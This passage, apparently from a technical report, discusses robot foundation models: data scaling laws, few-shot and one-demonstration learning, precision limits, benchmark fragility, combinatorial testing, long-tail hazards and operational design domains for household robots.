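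A model must also be large enough to learn from more data. Trained on the full 20,000 hours, Xiaomi's model succeeded 61% of the time with about two billion parameters, 75% with five billion and 79% with ten billion. Generalist AI found that its one-billion-parameter model stopped improving early in training, while models with six and seven billion parameters continued to improve.

### Good predictions don't guarantee good performance

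Prediction error is popular because a computer can compare thousands of predicted movements with recordings held back from training overnight, while a person has to reset the table after every trial on a real robot. But prediction error on recordings doesn't show how mistakes compound once the robot is moving. Hu and colleagues found that it often didn't match performance on real robots, so they used a tester's scores.

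EgoScale, by contrast, reports that prediction error closely tracked the completion score. This is useful evidence, but the paper compared only five amounts of data, and both measures improved as the amount grew. Any two measures that improve steadily with more data will look closely related. The evidence would be more convincing if prediction error could be used to identify the better of two models trained on the same amount of data.

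The EgoScale results also show how a good fit can mislead. Their formula for prediction error is logarithmic instead of a power law:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

Here every doubling of the data subtracts about 0.002 from the error. The formula fits the five results almost perfectly. The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The numbers make sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, an amount of video that Figure claims to collect in two months, so the curve must flatten before that point.

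The newest law in this area allows for both a bend and a floor. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after a movement so that the robot can compare possible plans. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and fitted this formula:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C} + E$$

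$C$ is the amount of computing used in training, $E$ is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The $\gamma$ term lets the line curve on a logarithmic graph. Models with lower prediction error planned better in simulation, and larger models also did better on a real arm. Developers can use the experiment to estimate what they might gain from more computing, but not how much another thousand hours of recordings would help.

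### How much data would 1% failure take?

Xiaomi's results can illustrate what a power law would mean for a household robot. Failures fell from 47% to 25% when the data increased eightfold, which gives an exponent of:

$$a = \frac{\ln(47/25)}{\ln 8} \approx 0.304$$

With this exponent, each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the remaining failures. The last doubling fits well, since failures fell from 31% to 25%. To get from 25% to 1%, failures would have to fall by a factor of 25, and the data would have to grow by:

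$$25^{1/0.304} \approx 40{,}000$$

Multiplying 20,000 hours by 40,000 gives about 800 million hours, or roughly 91,000 years of non-stop recording. This is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years, but the two calculations are unrelated.

The estimate of 800 million hours is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. It uses two results from four tasks, and the number of trials may have been small. Xiaomi's three model sizes scored 58%, 75% and 92% on the shoe task, which would match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. If the true success rates used in the calculation were 50% and 78% instead of 53% and 75%, the estimate would fall to about 50 million hours. If they were 56% and 72%, it would rise to about 90 billion.

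The calculation also extends a trend measured over an eightfold increase in data to a 40,000-fold increase. If some failures come from a weak gripper or a badly placed camera, the curve will flatten and the robot may never reach a 1% failure rate. Progress could instead be faster than calculated, because Xiaomi kept the post-training data and model size fixed when measuring the trend. Doubling the model's size cut failures from 25% to 21% without new recordings. Training on corrections, or on more demonstrations of the task itself, might help more than a larger model or more pre-training data.

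Hu and colleagues made a similar extrapolation and got a much smaller number. They estimated that a policy for placing a computer mouse would need data from 1,191 places, each with its own mouse, to score 0.99 in new surroundings. At 32 places an afternoon, four people could record that data in about 37 afternoons. They did not test this prediction. A score of 0.99 is also easier to reach than a 99% success rate, since their water-pouring policy scored 0.92 but succeeded only 85% of the time. And teaching one short task is clearly a different problem from teaching a robot to follow many instructions.

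Xiaomi could check the trend more cheaply by repeating the four tasks with a model pre-trained on all 100,000 hours. Under the power law, that model would fail about 15% of the time.

None of these experiments measured how the harm rate changes with more data. Robbyant ended a trial after a dangerous event such as a collision, but it reported only success and progress.

### Precision has its own curve

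More variety in the data helps a robot cope with new places and objects, but a robot that can put shoes on a rack in any home may still lack the precision to get a key into a lock. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied precision separately in simulation, where a robot arm fitted a square peg into a hole, stacked narrow blocks and rolled a ball to a target. They progressively reduced the margin for error in these tasks and trained more than 100 policies on different numbers of demonstrations. They based each success rate on 300 simulated attempts because they too found that prediction error wasn't a reliable guide to success.

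The failure rate followed a power law at every level of precision, but the exponent shrank as the tasks got harder. These are the results for the peg, along with what each exponent implies:

| Gap between peg and hole | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times as much |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times as much |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times as much |

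For stacking the narrowest blocks the exponent was only 0.06, so halving the failures would take about 100,000 times as much data.

The researchers then fitted a second formula for the number of demonstrations, $N$, needed to reach a given success rate when the gap is $P$ millimetres:

$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ depend on the task and the target success rate, and $c$ is a limit that no amount of data can overcome. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. As the gap approaches this limit, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the number of demonstrations needed. For 70% success, the fitted formula gives about 730 demonstrations at 10 mm, 9,300 at 5 mm and 100,000 at 4 mm. At 3 mm, tighter than any gap tested, it gives 1.6 billion. The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the training sets typically contained hundreds or low thousands of demonstrations.

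Changing the robot or the demonstrations can move the limit. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, so by this formula no amount of data would make a 3 mm gap achievable. Demonstrations from a more direct computer program lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original program made two small corrections at the edge of the hole before pushing the peg in, and the policy had trouble telling from the images which stage it was at. The more direct program failed about half the time when the gap was 5 mm, but its successful attempts were easier to learn from.

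The limit also fell to 1 mm when the researchers varied only the objects' positions, not their sizes or angles. In this experiment, varying the sizes and angles as well made precision harder. The result still needs testing on physical robots. If it holds, a factory robot that always uses the same peg and hole can reach a precision that would be much harder for a home robot, which has to handle locks and plugs of many shapes.

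## Does broad training remove the need for data on each task?

A robot model pre-trained on 100,000 hours of recordings may still be unable to fold a particular box. Developers usually teach it with task-specific data, meaning demonstrations of the task it will perform. If each task required hundreds of hours of demonstrations, a robot that did a thousand household jobs would need hundreds of thousands of hours on top of its pre-training.

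The claim that robots need a lot of data can mean that they need a lot in total, a lot for each task, or recordings from each place where they will work. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model might need half a million hours of pre-training and then learn to fold towels from one example, in a house absent from its training data.

### An hour of robot data

The strongest results with little task-specific data come from Generalist AI, which announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026. The company pre-trained it on more than half a million hours of people doing physical work with low-cost recording devices, and used no robot data at this stage. It then collected about an hour of robot data for each task. That hour had to teach the model both the task and how to control the robot. Generalist AI compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that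 had no pre-training:

| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Pre-training raised average success from 19% to 64% between the two versions of GEN-0, which is the clearest evidence of what it adds. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 has several possible causes. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, and Generalist AI also introduced new training methods, including some that let the model learn from its own attempts.

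Generalist AI chose these tasks and acknowledges that others it tried didn't reach 99%. The robot also repeated the same job, folding 200 boxes in a row and packing 100 phones, so it met much less variety than a robot that tidies a different room every day.

A more careful experiment supports the same conclusion. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* contains the results of 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The trials, which were blind and in random order, compared policies pre-trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained on a single task. Pre-training made the policies more successful and let them learn complex new tasks with a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed, even though GEN-1's pre-training dataset was roughly 300 times as large.

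Pre-training matters less when task-specific data is plentiful. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) cites a finding by Oh and colleagues that a policy with no pre-training can match the best performance of a pre-trained one if it has enough demonstrations that densely cover the task. Skild AI concludes that the main purpose of pre-training is to let a robot learn from one or a few examples.

### Learning from one demonstration

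Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on demonstrations of the new task, so it changes the model's parameters:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}})$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the set of parameters after $k$ adjustments, $L$ is the error on the task's demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters the opposite way. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a task.

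In-context imitation leaves the parameters as they are. The demonstration becomes part of the model's input, much like an example in a chatbot prompt. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes how this works for the successor to GEN-1:

1. A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds.
2. The recording, with its images and movements, goes into the model's context window, the stretch of recent input that it can use. GEN-1.5's window holds 30 seconds.
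3. The rest of the window fills with what the robot is sensing now.
4. The model predicts the next movements from everything in the window, the robot makes them, and new observations replace old ones.

In the notation used for ordinary policies, the robot draws its movements from:

$$\pi_{\theta_0}\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid d,\,o_t\right)$$

The only addition is the demonstration $d$. The parameters $\theta_0$ are the same for every task, so removing the demonstration leaves the model as it was before.

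Generalist AI didn't train GEN-1.5 to use demonstrations in this way and isn't sure why it can. One possible explanation is that physical work is repetitive. When a recording shows someone folding one shirt after another, a model can better predict how the person will fold the second shirt by using the first. GEN-1.5 may have learned to continue such patterns in general.

Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. Fine-tuning with ten gradient steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations per task, raised the success rate to 83%. The fine-tuning changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI doesn't give the number of trials. It says skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

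Generalist AI compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which seems right. The company chose the tasks without regard to what was in the pre-training data, which came from homes, warehouses and factories and probably included someone opening a jar. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a pre-trained model needs little data to start on a simple task than that it can learn an entirely new skill.

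### Ten-minute tasks from one video

Skild AI tried to test new skills more directly. It trained its model, S1, to follow demonstrations from the start. During training, the model received a video of a task and had to predict a robot's movements in the same task, often in a different room or with a different body. If a table holds a kettle, a mug and a plant, the scene alone doesn't show whether to make tea or water the plant, so the model has to infer the person's goal from the video to predict the movements.

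S1 then attempted tasks that Skild AI says were absent from its training, including cooking a pancake, making filter coffee and potting a plant. Some lasted up to ten minutes. For the plant-potting task, a person recorded one first-person video, and the robot started work 11 minutes after the recording began.

Skild AI trained two models on the same data and gave one video demonstrations and the other written instructions. With 100,000 hours of pre-training, the model that used videos succeeded in 66% of steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the other. The model that used instructions needed post-training on about 380 demonstrations of each new task to match the 66%. With 2,000, it reached 86%, so more data on the task itself still gave the best result.

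These are success rates for individual steps. When the robot failed, a person fixed the problem so that it could attempt the next step. With an independent 66% chance of success at each step, the robot would finish a five-step task without help only about 13% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and S1 often retries after a mistake, but a robot that succeeds at 66% of steps would still make coffee by itself much less often than two times out of three.

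With little task-specific data, pre-training also determines more of the robot's behaviour. Generalist AI taught GEN-1.5 to put a block in a bowl, and the robot sometimes sorted several blocks by colour, although no demonstration showed this. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot moved it out of the way. The company found more of this improvisation with fewer gradient steps. Improvising makes the robot better at recovering from surprises, but in a kitchen it might remove a lid that someone put on a pan of hot oil. Generalist AI warns in its account of GEN-1 that unplanned behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength.

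### Working in an unfamiliar home

Figure designed its Helix 2.5 tests to find out whether a robot needs recordings from the place where it works. The previous model, Helix 02, needed them, according to Infobae. For Helix 2.5, Figure recorded nothing in the 30 test homes and set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began. An AI model and then a person checked that none of these objects appeared in the task-specific data.

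Figure calls the results zero-shot, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that only the homes and objects were new to the robot. The robot had already trained on all three tasks elsewhere, and Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each task.

The company also trained policies on the same task-specific data without first pre-training them on Index, its dataset of human behaviour. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart:

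| Task | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's announcement gives the overall rate without pre-training as 9%.)

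An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so a modest improvement in skill could make a large difference to the score. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance $p$ of putting each one away. It clears the room with probability $p^{14}$. The 40% success rate with pre-training then implies that $p$ is about 94%, and the 5% rate without it implies about 81%. On this rough calculation, pre-training reduced the failure rate per toy by two-thirds and raised success on the whole task eightfold.

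The comparison is good evidence that broad pre-training can replace some of the data developers used to collect in each home. Helix 2.5 also needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). But the robot failed 44% of the time. A few hours of recordings from each home might have helped a lot, and Ai2 expects that reliable use may require such recordings.

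Recordings from other homes can also help. Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5, its kitchen-cleaning model, without the data that stationary robot arms had recorded in many other homes and places. In tests outside the range of its training data, the share of instructions the robot followed fell from 94% to 33%. The arms had a different body from the mobile robot in the test, so the variety of places they recorded seems to have helped even a different machine.

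Developers may not need a robot to record new situations, either. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested robots in situations that appeared only in videos of people. Adding the videos to training nearly doubled performance, but only if the model had already trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. With such a model, a developer could film someone working in a new kitchen instead of sending a robot and an operator there.

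### New combinations and harder tasks

A robot that can open a drawer and pick up a spoon may still fail when someone asks it to put the spoon in the drawer. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, tests this. Models train on 100 demonstrations per task and then attempt 18 single-step tasks, 16 combinations from the training data and 16 new combinations. Xiaomi published these success rates for its own model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and for others, including π0.5 and ABot-M0.6, the previous leader:

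| Model | Single steps | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |

The last two models were almost equally good at single steps, but Xiaomi's succeeded four times as often on new combinations. So a model can be good at individual steps without being good at combining them. Even Xiaomi's model did much better on combinations it had practised, although the choice of tasks could explain some of that difference.

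Xiaomi collected demonstrations for tasks that its own robot data didn't cover. It fine-tuned the model on a total of 36 hours of recordings for packing a phone, loading laundry into a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. The model succeeded in 75% of its 40 trials, ten per task, compared with 40% for π0.5 with the same recordings. Refilling the printer is difficult because paper bends easily. Xiaomi's model succeeded at it in seven of ten trials, and the best competing model in two. With 144 hours of data, all the models improved overall.

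Robots therefore still need data for many individual tasks, but less than they used to. Seconds of data can be enough for a first attempt at a simple task, and an hour can produce reliable performance on some repetitive ones. Xiaomi's model was pre-trained on 100,000 hours of data and then trained on an average of nine hours per task, but it still failed in a quarter of attempts.

None of these experiments suggests that robots need less data in total. The companies reduced the data for each task by collecting far more for pre-training. In Skild AI's comparison, with only 1,000 hours of pre-training, the model that used videos scored 43% on familiar tasks, while the one that used instructions scored 53%. The video model did better only with more data.

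### The case for engineering

Some roboticists think engineering can replace much of this data. In his essay on the 100,000-year data gap, Goldberg argues that robots should use models of physics, planning algorithms and tools built for the job in addition to data. *Science Robotics* published the essay in August 2025, during a debate in the journal about whether data will solve robotics.

A robot that moves parcels can use a camera and a learned model to find a parcel and estimate its shape. A program can then calculate where a suction cup will hold the parcel, whether the arm can lift its weight and which path avoids the shelf. The robot doesn't need thousands of demonstrations to learn that a heavy box tips when lifted by one corner, because an engineer can write the mechanics into the program. With a suction cup, the robot also doesn't need to learn how to grip cardboard with fingers.

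Goldberg also wants engineering to help solve the data problem. A robot that works well enough for customers to pay for it can record data on the job, as Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters do, and developers can use that data to improve it.

Other experiments support parts of this argument. According to Xu and colleagues' formula for peg-fitting, a wrist camera allowed tighter fits than any amount of extra data could. Ai2 trained MolmoBot with a planning program instead of human demonstrators, although the final policy was still learned.

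Figure takes the opposite view. In *Helix* (2025), which introduced its first model of that name, the company objects that teaching a robot one new behaviour took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. Homes contain too many kinds of object for engineers to write a program for each. In *Introducing Index*, Figure calls generalization "a data problem" and argues that robots will improve with more data, as other learned systems have.

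The recent results weaken half of Figure's objection, since 50 demonstrations can now be enough for a simple task. They don't settle the argument with Goldberg, because the experiments compared learned models with each other, not with a well-engineered alternative. Engineering has the clearest advantage where someone can describe the objects and forces in advance, as with parcels. Nobody can describe a crumpled towel as well, but the pre-trained Helix 2.5 folded all four towels in 62% of its attempts.

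The companies that rely most on data also do a lot of engineering. Generalist AI designed its own robot hands and describes GEN-1 as a system rather than just a model. The practical disagreement is about how much to engineer by hand before collecting millions more hours of data. Goldberg's approach depends on finding a first job that a robot can do well enough to sell. Parcel sorting was such a job in warehouses, but a household robot may have to handle many tasks before anyone wants to buy it.

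## Why can the situations a robot will meet not be listed in advance?

Ideally, a company would test a household robot in every situation it might meet before selling it. Suppose its engineers list ten things that vary between kitchens, such as the lighting, the layout, the object to pick up and the person nearby, and give each one ten possible values. That makes 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, combinations. At five minutes per trial, one robot working day and night would need about 95,000 years to try each combination once. A fleet of 1,000 robots would still need about 95 years.

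### Testing pairs instead of everything

Software testers handle the same problem by making sure that every pair of values appears together in at least one test, rather than testing every combination. The kitchen example has 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 100 pairs of values, which makes 4,500 pairs. Every trial sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs, which means a plan that never repeated a pair would need only 100 trials. One robot could run even 200 trials in less than 17 hours.

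Engineers call such a plan a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains that an array of strength $t$ includes every combination of values for any $t$ factors. Finding the smallest array is extremely hard, so programs generate one that is nearly as small.

The method works because most software faults are simple. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors caused most of the failures it studied between 1999 and 2004. A two-factor failure might occur only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long. They had not yet seen a fault that took seven factors to trigger. NIST therefore considers testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively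 exhaustive", within reason.

For the kitchen robot, covering every four-way combination would take at least 10,000 trials, or 35 days. Covering every six-way combination would take at least a million trials, or nine and a half years. The 200-trial plan covers all the pairs, but it can include at most 200 of the 1,000 combinations of any three factors. It could easily miss a scald that happens only when there is a hot drink, a low table and a toddler in the house.

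A robot's failures are also less consistent than a program's. A file name that is too long may crash a server every time, but a robot might carry a cup safely nine times and drop it on the tenth. So testing each combination once is not enough, and showing that a failure is rare can take many trials.

### Which factors should a tester vary?

Adding a known factor to a pairwise plan costs few extra trials. The bigger difficulty is knowing which factors to add. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer the most systematic list so far, called STAR-Gen. They start from a simple task such as "put carrot on plate" and ask whether a change affects what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movement it should make. This gives seven categories, which they divide into 22 axes:

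| What changes | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | Different lighting or a different camera angle |
| Instruction | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Movement | 2 | A carrot that looks the same but is heavier |
| Image and movement | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Instruction and movement | 4 | "Put the carrot in the sink" |
| Image and instruction | 1 | An object has a new colour, and the instruction mentions it |
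| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

Hidden differences such as weight, friction and fragility are easy to leave out of a test because they don't show up in a photograph of the scene. Gao and colleagues think their seven categories are complete for robots that use vision and language, but they expect other researchers to find more axes. They based the current axes on problems the field already knew about.

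Even the known axes take a lot of work to test. The researchers ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots and covered 14 of the 22 axes. In one set of tests, a model's success with one category of change was a poor guide to its success with another. Across models, scores in different categories had an average correlation of only 0.02, compared with 0.84 for scores on different visual changes. These correlations are rough because they come from a handful of models, but they are a reason not to assume that a robot that can work in dim light can also handle a heavier pan.

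### How fragile are trained models?

LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, shows how much a small change can matter. A robot arm does tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove, and many models now succeed more than 95% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a program that scored 91.7% without a trained policy. It looked up similar moments in the demonstrations and repeated the recorded movements.

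Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark with 10,030 test tasks. They changed seven things: the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of objects. Some changes were modest, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, while others moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene. The researchers also removed tasks that all or most of the models they tried could solve, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of such changes would be.

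On ordinary LIBERO, π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time. The table gives their success rates on LIBERO-Plus, along with those of OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more varied scenes. The last column is for MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
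| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 69.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 66.0% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Image quality | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 82.1% |

The varied training used more than 20,000 successful recordings and almost solved the camera problem. The recordings included new camera positions but no new starting positions for the arm, and the model still failed 70% of the time when the arm started somewhere new. So varied data helped most with a factor that the researchers had thought to vary. MCF-Proto did much better on starting positions by describing each movement relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates. A design change like this can help with a whole group of situations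 at once, though MCF-Proto still failed about a third of the starting-position tests.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction entirely, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks. When they told it to pick up the butter instead of the alphabet soup, it still picked up the soup. The model had apparently learned which movement went with which scene, so rewording the instruction made little difference. A home robot using such a model could also ignore a warning.

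The researchers then combined changes in pairs. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 85.75% of the time with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera position. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed about 49% of the time with both (0.8575 × 0.573), but it succeeded 37.7% of the time. The researchers found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of the 15 pairs. Pairwise testing would detect these interactions, but it is risky to assume that a robot that copes with each change separately will cope with several together.

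LIBERO-PRO varies the objects' appearance and position, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when objects were moved far enough from their usual places, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, a model reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. Models could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two.

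π0 succeeded in 69% of the layout tests in LIBERO-Plus, so its score of zero in LIBERO-PRO depends on how far the testers moved things. Many of the LIBERO-Plus layout tests only added other objects to the scene. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures the effect of severity directly. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded 63% of the time with the mildest shift in the camera's position, 46% with a larger one and 29% with the largest.

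The LIBERO results show that a success rate near 100% can fall sharply after a change that a person would hardly notice. The models tested had all been fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated scenes, which probably makes them more fragile than a robot trained in hundreds of homes. Helix 2.5, for instance, completed 56% of its attempts in homes it had never seen.

### The same movement can be safe or dangerous

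A change in the surroundings can also make a task dangerous, even if the robot completes it with exactly the same movement.

In LIBERO's simulated stove task, a robot arm succeeds by gripping a knob and rotating it to turn on the stove. In a real kitchen, the same rotation heats soup if there is a pan of it on the burner, but starts a fire if someone has left a tea towel there. The joint angles, speed and force can be identical in both cases, so a tester can't approve the movement without considering what is on the burner. A rule against turning on a burner with something on it would prevent the fire, but would also stop the robot from heating the soup.

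Some facts that matter aren't visible. The clear liquid in a glass by the sink might be water or drain cleaner, and a robot told to hand the glass to a guest would make the same movement either way. Models differ in how well they detect even visible hazards.

Self-driving cars face similar problems. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car's training data would certainly include people, poles and stop signs, but it might not include this combination.

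### How many kinds of event are still unseen?

Situations that are each rare can be common as a group. If a robot could meet 100,000 kinds of event that each happen once in a million tasks, it would meet one about every ten tasks. Engineers call this large collection of rare events the long tail.

Nobody can list what is missing from a log, but there is a simple way to estimate how often it will turn up. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

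$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of events recorded so far, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. An event that is the only one of its kind would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Exactly $N_1$ of the $N$ events are like this, so $N_1/N$ is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

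Suppose a robot has recorded 10,000 events, and 200 kinds of event appear only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 200 / 10,000, or 2%. If the robot meets 500 events a day, around ten of tomorrow's will be of kinds it has not recorded before.

The estimate assumes that tomorrow's events will come from the same sorts of places as the recorded ones. It will be too low if the company tests with single adults and then starts selling to families with small children. It also depends on how finely the events are sorted. If a red mug and a blue mug count as different kinds, the robot will constantly meet new kinds, though most of them will be harmless.

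A trained policy can often handle kinds of events it hasn't seen, but it may have to do so very reliably. Russell Ong, a former self-driving specialist who now works for the data company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers have learned they need something closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. If a household robot had to handle 99.997% of events correctly, and 2% of events were of new kinds, it could mishandle at most 0.15% of the new ones, even if it never made a mistake with familiar ones.

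### Why fixing each problem may not be enough

The obvious way to deal with the tail is to test, fix whatever goes wrong and test again. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two imaginary cars to show how this can fail. Both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and both have a billion miles of testing. The only difference is how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | Car with 100 kinds | Car with 100,000 kinds |
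|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1,000, mostly once each |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those kinds | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

Engineers could fix about a thousand separate problems in the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise and make it only 1% safer. Both cars have the same accident record before the fixes, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. This estimate uses the share of surprises in testing that were the only one of their kind to estimate the share of future surprises that will be new. It is close to zero for the car with 100 kinds, because almost none of them will appear just once, and about 99% for the car with 100,000. A robot developer could do the same calculation with its own list of failures.

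Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and no one knows how heavy the tail is for household robots. His example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Progress would be faster if training a robot to handle a wet glass also helped it handle a wet plate. Progress could also be slower, because a fix may fail. Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with school buses, and Koopman cites a 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried to help train them to stop for the buses, but it didn't work. School buses are common, but Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, so even an ordinary object can be one.

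Readers of the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* disagreed about whether this matters in practice. One objected that technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. Another replied that this software is still full of bugs and useful only because it doesn't need to be very reliable. Both points apply to a household robot. It can learn to fold towels through years of harmless mistakes, but it can't learn to carry hot oil that way because a spill could burn someone.

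Hostile people can widen the range further by creating unusual situations on purpose, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes.

### Limiting where a robot works

A developer can avoid part of the tail by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant to work in. A robotaxi company might operate only on mapped streets in one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. The car can check its location and speed continuously, and the company can stop the service when the forecast is bad. A passenger's request is usually just a destination, so the company can refuse any trip that leaves the area.

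Restricting the domain doesn't produce a complete list of situations, though. Robotaxis met those school buses on streets where they were supposed to drive. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) warns that even in simple surroundings a vehicle must cope with conditions that nobody has tested. In an ordinary car, the driver handles those conditions.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, gives engineers a way to think about what remains. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't make out a pedestrian in low sun. It divides situations into four areas, which would look like this for a kitchen robot:

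| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Putting a plastic cup in an empty sink | Carrying a full kettle past a child |
| Unknown | An odd-shaped mug that the robot happens to handle well | A danger that no one has thought of yet |

Developers deal with known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the domain. They search for unknown hazards through testing, and can then deal with any they find in the same way. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptably low, but not to find every hazard.

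That reasoning has to go into the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), developers can never completely rule out unknown factors in an open environment, so the safety case should explain how it deals with them. Koopman (2024) questions whether the usual definition of a safety case fits such systems, because it refers to "a given operating environment", while real environments change and no one can define them completely.

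The conditions in which a household robot operates are harder to restrict and check than those of a self-driving car. Streets have standard signs and lane markings, but every family arranges its kitchen differently and may rearrange it at any time. If the manual limits the robot to homes without children, the robot has to detect when a child visits.

Free-form requests make the domain even larger. An owner could combine 50 actions, 200 objects and 50 places into 500,000 requests, even without conditions such as "but don't wake the baby". Each request can create a new situation in a familiar room. Moving bleach between shelves is usually harmless, but the robot shouldn't put it next to the children's juice, even if the owner asks.

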